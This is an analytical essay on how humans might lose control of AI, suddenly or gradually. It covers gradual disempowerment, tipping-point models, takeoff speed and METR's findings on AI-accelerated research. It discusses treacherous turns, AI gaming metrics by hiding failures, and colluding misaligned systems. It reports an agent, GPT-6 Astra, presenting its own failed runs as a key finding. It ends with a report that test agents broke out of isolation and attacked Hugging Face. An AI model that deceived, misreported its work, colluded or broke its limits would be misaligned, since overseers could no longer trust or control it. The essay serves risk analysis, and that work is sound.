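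Leaders may also not want the advice. One participant in the debate pointed out that Hugo Chávez imposed price controls as president of Venezuela, even though he could have had the world's best economists tell him they would do harm. Davidson built the strongest version of the theory he could around this weakness. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and customers prefer systems that flatter them. Companies stop selling systems that tell unwelcome truths, because those truths make them look bad. People adopt ideologies that justify giving ever more resources to AI, and a sensible minority ends up with less than 1% of the world's wealth. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever users can check it, and that truthfulness might extend to other subjects. Company staff would also want truthful models for themselves.

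His objection is much stronger against the claim that everyone would lose power than against the claim that most people would. If a handful of owners still command the AI, most people have lost control to those owners, but humanity has not strictly lost control of AI. That distinction may not console the strikers in the tax example, but it changes what has to be prevented.

### Ownership and the vote

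People would still own things even if nobody earned a wage. Davidson argues that all income would then go to the owners of capital, who are human, and that AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages too, competition among ever more copies would push those wages down to the cost of running them. Alternatively, governments could tax AI wages at more than 50%. Owners would also decide which cultural products sold, through what they bought. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a special kind of company for AI agents, with human owners. It adds that protection against other kinds of disempowerment would be political, since people could still vote and regulate AI.

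Kulveit replies that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Davidson counters that this has always been true. But people who live only on their investments have more to lose than people who can also work, because they can't earn the money back. A pensioner whose pension disappears may go hungry. Most people also own too little to live on, so ownership would mainly protect those who are already rich. At the time of the debate in 2025, most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in several leading AI companies.

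The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni cites, thinks people could live off what they own, as retirees do, as long as humans and AI accept the same law. But a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is much stronger. An agreement about property would therefore be most trustworthy while people could still punish a breach severely.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people who remain numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority after losing effective influence. Kulveit gives the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had considerable influence over customs duties and could spend the revenue. Officials still collect the money in the king's name, but he no longer has a say over the duties and cannot spend the revenue.

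A critic objected that British kings did not lose their powers quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew this. An analogous loss of control to AI would begin with violent takeovers, which is closer to sudden loss. The history seems right, and it counts against the idea that nobody would resist a gradual loss of control. But it does not show that resistance would succeed, since the kings who fought lost.

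### The record of past automation

Kulveit and colleagues accept that new machines have usually made people better off in the long run, but they argue that people benefited because economies and states still needed them. When power looms replaced weavers, factories still needed workers for other jobs. If AI can do those other jobs too, we can learn little from the historical record about what happens next.

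Mohseni reports that the economics writer Noah Smith argues most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every task. Because the amount of AI is limited, it would be most profitable to use it where its advantage was greatest and leave the remaining work to people. Smith allows an exception if energy can be turned into more computing power, because it might then be profitable to divert the energy that keeps people alive into making more AI. His argument therefore depends on AI remaining scarce, or on laws that reserve enough resources for humans.

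The step from lost influence to extinction is the weakest in the theory. A critic estimated that feeding everyone now costs about 1% of world output, and the share would fall if AI made the economy much larger. Another participant replied that keeping people alive is a low standard, and that letting them live comfortably costs far more. That is true, but living badly is different from going extinct. A rich economy run by AI could easily afford to keep humanity alive, but people would no longer decide whether it did.

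### Resistance and reversal

People often delegate without losing control. Patients trust surgeons, and shareholders trust managers, but both can go elsewhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that people can likewise depend on AI without being disempowered, and that disempowerment becomes permanent only when they lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. Davidson adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it, and that they could use powerful AI to help them respond. He therefore favours leaving most of the work until the problem starts to appear.

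That would be good advice if people's ability to respond stayed the same. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this ability declines along with people's influence, because voters, workers and customers lose their leverage together. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) expects skills to decline as well. The grid company from the earlier example would then have to train new engineers before it could stop using its AI, and there might be nobody left to teach them.

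Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues leave out almost everyone who would fight back. Both include feedback that worsens people's decline but none that slows it, as though people would not react. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Predictions can also provoke action. Marx predicted conflict between workers and capitalists, and movements inspired by him set out to bring it about.

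Jedlička expects something similar with AI. People whose livelihoods depend on it could form one political bloc, and people who have lost work or autonomy could form another. Many in the second group would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. Countries would also take different paths. The European Union has stronger traditions of market regulation and job protection than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. The result could be revolts, reversals and sharp differences between regions rather than a smooth worldwide decline.

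This is a serious objection to the prediction that disempowerment would be global and to any suggestion that it is inevitable, but it is a weaker objection to the proposed mechanism. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Hollywood's writers, another of his examples, went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI, but they had leverage because studios still needed scripts. Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces equipped with AI to contain a later uprising. If they are right that people's influence depends on being needed, resistance has its best chance while AI still depends on the people resisting, which may be before most of them feel they have lost anything.

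People might also not want to reverse the change. Davidson thinks handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome, because humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing might be a grave mistake. Krook argues that people would lose their autonomy even to AI that acted in their best interests. These views are compatible, since people can lose control and still be well governed. But the better AI governs, the less reason people have to test whether they could still overrule it, so they might not discover that they can't until they first need to.

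## Mixed cases and the point of no return

People could lose control of their AI systems gradually, through years of dependence, but discover suddenly, and too late, that they can't overrule them. Many cases are mixed like this, because "gradual" and "sudden" each cover five questions at once: how fast AI's abilities grow, how fast people lose control, whether any AI system intends the loss, whether people notice it at the time, and whether they can undo it.

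### Five separate questions

| Case | Abilities grow fast | People lose control fast | An AI intends it | People notice | People can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss as usually pictured | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradual loss as usually pictured | No | No | No | No | Yes, for years |
| Flash Crash of 2010 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| *AI 2027* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
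| Total dependence within a year | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Irrevocable handover by a vote | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The answers don't always go together, since the other four cases match neither of the first two rows. For any two questions, at least one of those four cases combines the first row's answer to one with the second row's answer to the other. In *AI 2027*, for example, the loss is fast and permanent but goes unnoticed.

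In the Flash Crash, the American stock market lost nearly $1 trillion in value, and prices recovered within half an hour. The fall began with one large order and continued as high-frequency algorithms sold, but traders had spent years handing so much of their work to algorithms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, and Chile's 1973 military coup as a precedent for sudden loss. Neither example fits its label well. The traders lost control in minutes and soon regained it. The Chilean army needed no leap in ability to overthrow the government, and its dictatorship ended after 17 years.

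### A slow erosion that ends in a breakdown

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano describes a slow loss of control that ends in a fast one. The slow part happens because trial and error can teach a machine to achieve anything people can quickly score, such as fewer complaints about the police, but works much less well for what they actually want, which is good policing. At first, reducing complaints also improves policing. But eventually the easiest way to reduce complaints is to hide police failures and stop people from complaining, and an AI system that learns from the score will do that. People can correct the score until the corrections become too complicated for anyone to check.

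The fast part comes from selection, because developers keep the systems that do well in training, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to do well so that it gets used. Such systems make their treacherous turn once people depend on AI so much that they could not recover if many systems failed together. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures could set off many others. It could also be bloodless if, for example, military leaders gave an order, found that their automated forces ignored it, and ran into the same problem when they tried to respond.

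The trigger in Kasirzadeh's perfect storm scenario could bring down AI along with everything else, but Christiano's breakdown leaves behind powerful systems that people probably can't get rid of. Christiano adds that if engineers are good at stopping small failures, people may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them act.

The slow part might not last long. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano suggested that it could take roughly a year, because he expected AI capable of causing catastrophe to arrive only shortly before an explosion in technology. He still considered it the part that mattered, since it contains the last moments when people could still act. His median forecast was that people would avoid the catastrophe.

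Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that a partial loss of control would be unstable. People with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to build more trustworthy AI and repair the damage, while people who had lost the power to repair it would go on to lose nearly everything. He allowed that control could vary by country, with AI ruling the United States and China while humans still ruled Japan. Shulman's argument is persuasive if people can tell how trustworthy their AI is, but in Christiano's story they can't, because all their measurements look good.

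### Vulnerability that waits for a trigger

Stix and colleagues distinguish the slow stage from the fast one more sharply. They describe a "state of vulnerability" in which a loss of control needs only a trigger, and compare it to sitting on a powder keg. People can create this state by giving AI more and more high-stakes work. AI systems can also create it by exploiting security flaws to obtain resources that nobody meant them to have.

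The spark could be misalignment or what Stix and colleagues call pure malfunction, an error with no unintended goal behind it. Users of two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, found an example when they asked about a certain rare string of characters and the model explained the word "distribute" instead. Stix and colleagues think that most paths from a state of vulnerability end in a loss of control, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. For illustration, if the chance of a spark were 2% a year, the chance of at least one would be about 33% over 20 years and 64% over 50.

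Misalignment is more dangerous than malfunction alone because a misaligned system may resist repair. People can usually fix a system that has merely broken if they can survive the outage, so malfunction alone would cause a lasting loss of control mainly where dependence was already extreme. Stix and colleagues also consider a loss of control implausible without any malfunction. That view excludes gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems can do exactly what their owners ask.

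### An erosion that takes months

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on AI and national security, describes how dependence on AI could reinforce itself without anyone wanting it to. In the paper's account, once AI sets the pace of business, companies need more AI to keep up, until nobody can remove it from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse.

A gradual loss of control can happen quickly, and the number of months it takes matters less than how many chances people get to correct course. Companies could hand purchasing to AI in January, pricing and hiring in April, and so much else by September that nobody could distribute food or medicine without it. This would be a gradual loss, because each transfer is small and none is decisive alone, but a parliament that needs a year to pass a law would have no chance to respond. An electricity company that needs five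 years to train engineers could be just as unable to respond to a change that took three years.

### Handing over decisions on purpose

People might also give up control deliberately. In a November Axios article, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. The reasoning is that if AI can prevent disasters demonstrably better than people can, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical.

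Mills cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, including one in favour of turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that people would often want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He opposed letting AI govern society but often favoured letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

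Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that the CEO also saw reasons to slow or stop some uses of AI, including having it develop more powerful AI by itself. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

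Most of the remarks Mills quoted concern particular tasks, so they are largely compatible with Amodei's answer. But governing consists mostly of tasks like these, including drafting a budget, assessing benefit claims and deciding which district loses electricity first. A country could automate each of them for good reasons and end up with an AI government that nobody voted for.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests a better test, which is whether people could reverse a decision in practice and not just in theory. If a parliament let AI run the hospitals and dismissed everyone who could take over again, it would lose control of the hospitals, even if the vote was public, democratic and unanimous.

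Control also depends on understanding. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. A parliament in that position might still be able to take decisions back but not know which ones it should take back.

### How slow pressure can cause a sudden change

A simple equation shows how a slow cause can have a sudden effect that is hard to reverse. Let *x* be the amount of control humans have and *r* the pressure of dependence, and suppose that control changes at the rate

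dx/dt = −r + x − x³

The pressure reduces control. The term *x* represents how control sustains itself, because people who oversee AI stay practised, informed and powerful enough to keep doing so. Once *x* is negative, the same term makes the lack of control sustain itself. The term −*x*³ stops *x* from growing without limit in either direction. With no pressure, *x* settles at either 1 (high control) or −1 (low control).

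| Pressure *r* | Where *x* settles, starting from high control |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 |
| 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 0.39 | −1.16 |

Control falls by about a third as the pressure rises from 0 to 0.38, then collapses when the pressure rises by another 0.01. The high-control state exists only where *x* − *x*³ equals the pressure, *r*. For positive *x*, *x* − *x*³ peaks at 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, when *x* is 1/√3, so the high-control state no longer exists above that pressure.

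The collapse is also hard to reverse. Reducing the pressure *r* back to 0.38, or even to 0, does not restore high control, because the low-control state disappears only when *r* falls below about −0.385. At negative pressure, a society would deliberately do without AI even where using it was convenient.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody has measured *x* or *r*, and human control may not behave this way. The shape of the curve comes from research on tipping points in nature. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) explains that it captures the essential features of abrupt shifts in systems as different as ecosystems and the climate. The paper also says that a system may change very little before it tips, and that models are usually too inaccurate to predict where the threshold is.

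A system can tip when pressure passes a critical level, but *Tipping points in open systems* (2011) also covers random shocks and changes that come too fast for the system to adapt. A shock resembles the spark in Stix and colleagues' powder keg, and a change that comes too fast resembles an erosion that takes months. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) studies a model in which plant-eating animals thrive if their food supply gradually starts growing faster, but die out if the same change happens too quickly. Similarly, a society might cope with a level of AI use that arrives gradually but be overwhelmed if the same level arrives all at once.

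*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) applies similar mathematics to human skills. In its model, people delegate more when AI is better than they are, unused skills fade, and relearning a skill requires having some of it left. In the simulations, people keep over 80% of their skill while AI performs below 80% of expert level. Once AI reaches 90%, they keep only 16%, and taking the AI away barely helps them recover the rest.

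The evidence for this threshold is thin. Park and colleagues fitted the rate of forgetting to results from four groups (students, doctors, pilots and satellite navigation users), but they used only one measurement from each, so the model would have matched almost any results. By their own measure, GPT-4 passed the threshold in March 2023. No general collapse of professional skills has followed, although skills can take many years to fade. Their claim that recovery would be nearly impossible also depends on their assumption about relearning. Children start with none of these skills and still learn them, as long as there are people who can teach them.

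### The point of no return

The point of no return is the moment after which humans can no longer regain control, whether or not anyone notices it. It can come well after the pressure passes the threshold but before the visible collapse.

Suppose that the pressure in the equation has been 0.38 for a long time, so that control, *x*, is 0.63, and that the pressure then rises to 0.39 and stays there. If one unit of time is a month, which is another arbitrary choice, control is still 0.52 after 16.5 months and 0.34 after 23 months, but it reaches −1 just over three months later.

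If people reduce the pressure to 0.3 at any time in the first 23 months, control recovers. After that, the same reduction comes too late, even though *x* is still positive. Holding the pressure at 0.39 would not help at any stage. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) works out the general rule that systems like this can survive crossing a threshold if they do not go too far past it or stay there too long. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek find cases in which reversing a trend tips the system. A country that switched off all its AI overnight might likewise cause the breakdown it was trying to prevent.

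Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors of *AI 2027*, made a similar point in an earlier essay. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), he argued that the date to worry about is the day when people working to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. He gave three examples:

- A developer has a superhuman AI safely locked up but doesn't know how to align it, and rivals who can't be persuaded of the danger are about to build and release their own.
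- Modest AI systems make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow progress or keep AI out of positions of power.
- AI-driven persuasion has made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

Kokotajlo's point of no return is broader than the usual one, because it can come while people still control every AI system.

On either definition, a pause has to come before the point of no return, and a pause that comes before the visible crisis may still be too late. In *AI 2027*, if the authorities announced a pause in 2029, it would come before the killing starts but more than a year after people had probably lost their last chance to enforce one. In Christiano's story, the last chance comes before the point at which people could not recover from a widespread failure of AI systems, and it has passed by the time an automated army ignores an order.

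There may be no single point of no return, which weakens this argument. Whether people can still recover depends on what they are able to do. In the equation, they have 16.5 months if they can reduce the pressure only to 0.38, 23 months if they can reduce it to 0.3, and nearly 25 if they can remove it completely. A government and a small company would have different deadlines, and people would disagree about which measures were realistic. Kokotajlo himself accepted that influence might disappear gradually over several years, and that this might already have begun.

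So "point" is probably the wrong word for what could be a blurred range, and nobody should expect to date it exactly. This uncertainty is a poor reason to wait. People who don't know how drastically they will be able to act should plan for the early end of the range, even though they may give up some of AI's benefits sooner than they needed to. They can also move the whole range later by preparing stronger measures in advance. For example, the grid company has more time if it still employs engineers who can balance the grid by hand.

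## Whether fast AI progress makes a sudden loss more likely

The speed of AI progress could be good evidence about whether humans would lose control suddenly or gradually, but a sudden loss doesn't by definition require fast progress. The Flash Crash and Chile's coup both happened fast without any leap in AI's abilities. Even so, people often treat a forecast of how fast AI will improve as a forecast of how humans would lose control of it. They usually infer that one system will take control suddenly if AI starts improving itself and leaps ahead within months, and that people will hand over control gradually if progress is smooth.

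The argument about speed is mostly about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to surpassing top human experts at nearly everything.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on takeoff

In 1965, I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and called the result an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known case that it would be quick. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he predicted a jump that would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades. In his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he examines whether each improvement an AI makes to itself would make it capable enough to find the next one. One of his reasons for thinking it would is that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees' and have much the same design, yet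 only humans have worked out how to reach the moon.

Paul Christiano replied in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that already changes the world a great deal. He argued that companies try to make AI useful at every stage, while evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees good at technology. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

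Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards. Economic output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. A slow takeoff could also include a sudden loss of control, as Christiano's own story of failure does. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

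### How AI could speed up its own development

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes recursive self-improvement as AI designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic says this has not happened yet. In a weaker version that is already under way, people use AI for the research that produces better AI.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages. First, more capable AI does more research work. Second, this work adds to the total research effort, though researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Third, the added effort produces more capable AI. With a fixed supply of chips, progress will keep accelerating only if the loop as a whole is strong enough.

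Much depends on the strength of the loop. In a made-up example, AI's abilities double in the first year, and each later doubling takes a fixed proportion of the time the previous one took.

| Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 25% longer than the last | 33 years |
| As long as the last | 10 years |
| 20% less time than the last | 4½ years |
| Half as long as the last | 2 years |

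If progress instead became twice as fast once and then held steady, ten doublings would take five years, which is close to the total in the third row. But progress in the third row keeps accelerating, so the tenth doubling takes about seven weeks, compared with six months in the steady case. Evidence that progress has sped up is therefore not enough to show that an explosion has begun.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

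By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain.

Anthropic's speed test is more informative because the task stays the same. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedups depend on how inefficient the original code was, but the comparison between models is fair.

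The most important evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks on the assessment and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

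The doubling is a rough estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't properly check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

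If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half of the progress and only the algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in Cotra's simple model, progress on algorithms grows only with the square root of labour, and tripling it takes nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra's tentative figure is ten times the labour, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

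On the same assumptions, quadrupling the original pace would require algorithms to improve seven times as fast, which would take 49 times the original labour. Companies could never hire enough people to do this, but they might be able to run enough copies of an AI.

### One jump or a continuing acceleration

A second piece of evidence is the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Developers first train a model to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, tested on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

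The start of an explosion might look like this, but so might a company putting a backlog of research to use. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed for two years to scale up this stage of training. In gw's account, OpenAI released a model around March 2026 that combined two years of research, and the company could then quickly use computing power that it had not been able to use well before. gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but thinks that any other explanation should have to be more convincing.

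Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. According to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Two broader indexes of AI's abilities do not show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The sevenfold figure is larger than METR's doubling, but it is weaker evidence of self-improvement.

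Even the doubling could be a one-time jump in the rate of progress rather than a continuing acceleration. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and found that progress had sped up on three of them. A pair of straight lines fitted those three best, with one line for older models and another, two to three times steeper, for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. However, several accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, and the analysis dates from April, before most of the evidence that METR used.

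*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, makes a similar argument about Anthropic. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then stayed at the new level. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI were driving a general acceleration, we would expect the industry's pace to have doubled twice by now, but each company's has doubled only once. Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later.

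Davidson partly answers such doubts by arguing that if AI did not supply much extra labour, the faster progress must have come from ordinary research becoming more productive than anyone thought, which would also strengthen the loop at its third stage. But the gain may have come from one unusually fruitful technique, and researchers can't count on finding another. AI is very probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic already, but it is much less certain that the speed-up will keep reinforcing itself.

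### What could slow the loop down

Computing power is the hardest bottleneck for better AI to remove, because designing a better experiment does not produce the chips to run it. Davidson thinks METR's findings count against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. They don't test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at a scale nobody can yet afford to try. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

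People are another bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a process that stays slow limits the speed of the whole. If AI did 90% of the research instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old pace, the research would go only ten times as fast. Anthropic already has this problem because engineers cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

Work that takes judgement may stay with people longest. In Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI's researchers asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This was an early result from a test of a single technique.

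Epoch AI also tried to hand over some of its own work to AI models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment on other models but limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including two newer ones, met the employee standard.

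A much larger experiment had a similar result. For twelve weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 AI agents that wrote studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the agents as reliable at checking work when they ran the code, but short of new ideas. Most of the studies were on small models, so they do not directly test research at a leading company.

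Anthropic replies that AI research rarely depends on brilliant ideas. It says researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that Claude is already good at this. It also argues that Claude's judgement is improving. It asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction. In November 2025, its best model made a better suggestion than the researcher 51% of the time, and by April 2026 the figure was 64%. However, a Claude model judged the suggestions, and at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

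Poor judgement is therefore an obstacle today, but it would be unwise to rely on it for long. Epoch AI had to drop one task, making basic charts, because a model had become good enough to take it over. A limit on computing power looks more durable, but it might not slow progress enough to reassure people. If it held progress to five times the old pace, AI would still make a decade's worth of progress in two years.

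### How long a takeoff might last

In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence lasts one year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would last about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to lengthen this, not counting any speedup from research done by AI.

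Lifland and colleagues' November update implies that the takeoff could be shorter. They expect AI to replace human AI researchers during 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that it will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If both happen in 2027, the takeoff will last less than a year. But less than three months earlier, the speed-up that they now infer from METR's report had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their model. Because the model can be so wrong about the next three months, its forecasts for the next year deserve limited trust and could err in either direction.

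### From fast progress to sudden loss

A fast takeoff could make a sudden loss more likely by widening the gap between the leader and everyone else. A rival that is three months behind today has about three months of progress to make up. If the leader's progress becomes ten times as fast, a three-month lag amounts to two and a half years of progress at the old rate. A gap that large would make it easier for one system to overpower the rest. The argument is weaker if rivals can steal the leader's work. Lifland and colleagues think China probably could steal the training recipe for an AI that replaces human researchers, and perhaps the model itself.

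Faster progress also leaves less time to find mistakes. Anthropic worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, until people lose control. For example, if a fault affected one action in a thousand and became twice as common with each generation, it would affect about half of all actions after nine generations. People would have nine years to notice the trend if a new generation arrived every year, but only nine months if one arrived every month. This seems the better of the two reasons to connect speed with sudden loss, because it applies even if no company has a large lead.

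A fast takeoff could also cause a sudden loss of control before a gradual loss already under way was complete. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't speed up some processes, such as waiting for an election or learning what a drug does over decades of use. If society would take fifteen years to become hopelessly dependent on AI, and AI became able to seize power in two, any loss of control in those two years would probably be sudden. This argument is about which kind of loss would come first, so it implies that sudden loss is a larger share of the danger, but not that it is more likely.

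None of these points gives an AI a reason to take control or shows that it could succeed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Alternatively, fast progress could compress a gradual loss of control into a year or less, perhaps first inside the AI companies. Anthropic's engineers can't keep up with the code Claude writes, so another instance of Claude now checks every proposed change before it goes in. Anthropic had good reason to add this check, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The next transfer of work may be equally well justified. Within a year, a company could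 go from reviewing code to reviewing summaries of reviews, and then to approving whatever its AI systems recommended. No single decision would give control away, and outsiders might notice only the last step.

Fast AI progress is moderate evidence for a sudden loss of control. It is stronger evidence that people would have little time to react, whether the loss is sudden or gradual.

### From smooth progress to gradual loss

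The other half of the inference is weaker, because abilities can grow smoothly while the outcome of a conflict changes quickly. In chess, for example, ignoring draws, a player rated 200 points below an opponent wins about 24% of their games, a player rated 200 points above wins 76%, and a player rated 500 points above wins 95%. An AI that gained 100 points a year on its human opponents would take seven years to go from winning 24% of games to winning 95%.

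If an AI kept trying to take control as it improved, people would see it succeed more often each year. But an AI planning a treacherous turn would wait until it expected to succeed. People would see no attempts for seven years, then one that probably succeeded, so the loss of control would be sudden even though the AI's progress had been smooth.

Smooth progress gives less capable systems time to fail publicly and researchers time to learn from those failures. This helps only if people use the time well, and seven years without incident could just as easily persuade them to stop looking for problems.

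### Several rivals of similar strength

Smooth progress also makes it more likely that several companies will have AI of about the same strength, so that no single system can overpower the others. There is some recent evidence for this. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI pulled ahead for a while by speeding up in 2024, and Anthropic caught up and took the lead by speeding up in late 2025.

Whether rival AI systems make people safer depends on how their faults are related. If three systems each have a 20% chance of being misaligned, and those chances are independent, all three will be misaligned 0.8% of the time and at least one will be misaligned 49% of the time. Three systems are then much safer than one if a single aligned system can stop the misaligned ones, but more dangerous if a single misaligned system can do irreparable harm before the others respond. If all three share the same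 fault because their developers trained them in the same way, both figures are 20%, and three systems are no safer than one. Misaligned systems might also collude against people, as the American and Chinese systems do in *AI 2027*.

Competition between equally strong AI systems helps protect against one rogue system with unusual faults, but it offers little protection against a fault common to the whole industry. Companies with close competitors are also under the most pressure to let AI make decisions without waiting for a person. Having several equally strong systems could therefore lower the risk of a sudden loss of control while raising the risk of a gradual one.

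## What incidents and growing dependence show so far

People usually cite incidents in which AI systems have broken out of their limits as evidence for sudden loss of control, and figures on how much people already rely on AI as evidence for gradual loss. Both are more direct evidence about how people might lose control of AI than the pace of AI progress is.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It gave each agent, an AI system that works through a task by itself, a program with a known security flaw. The agent had to use that flaw to steal a hidden piece of text. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but hundreds of them worked together and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

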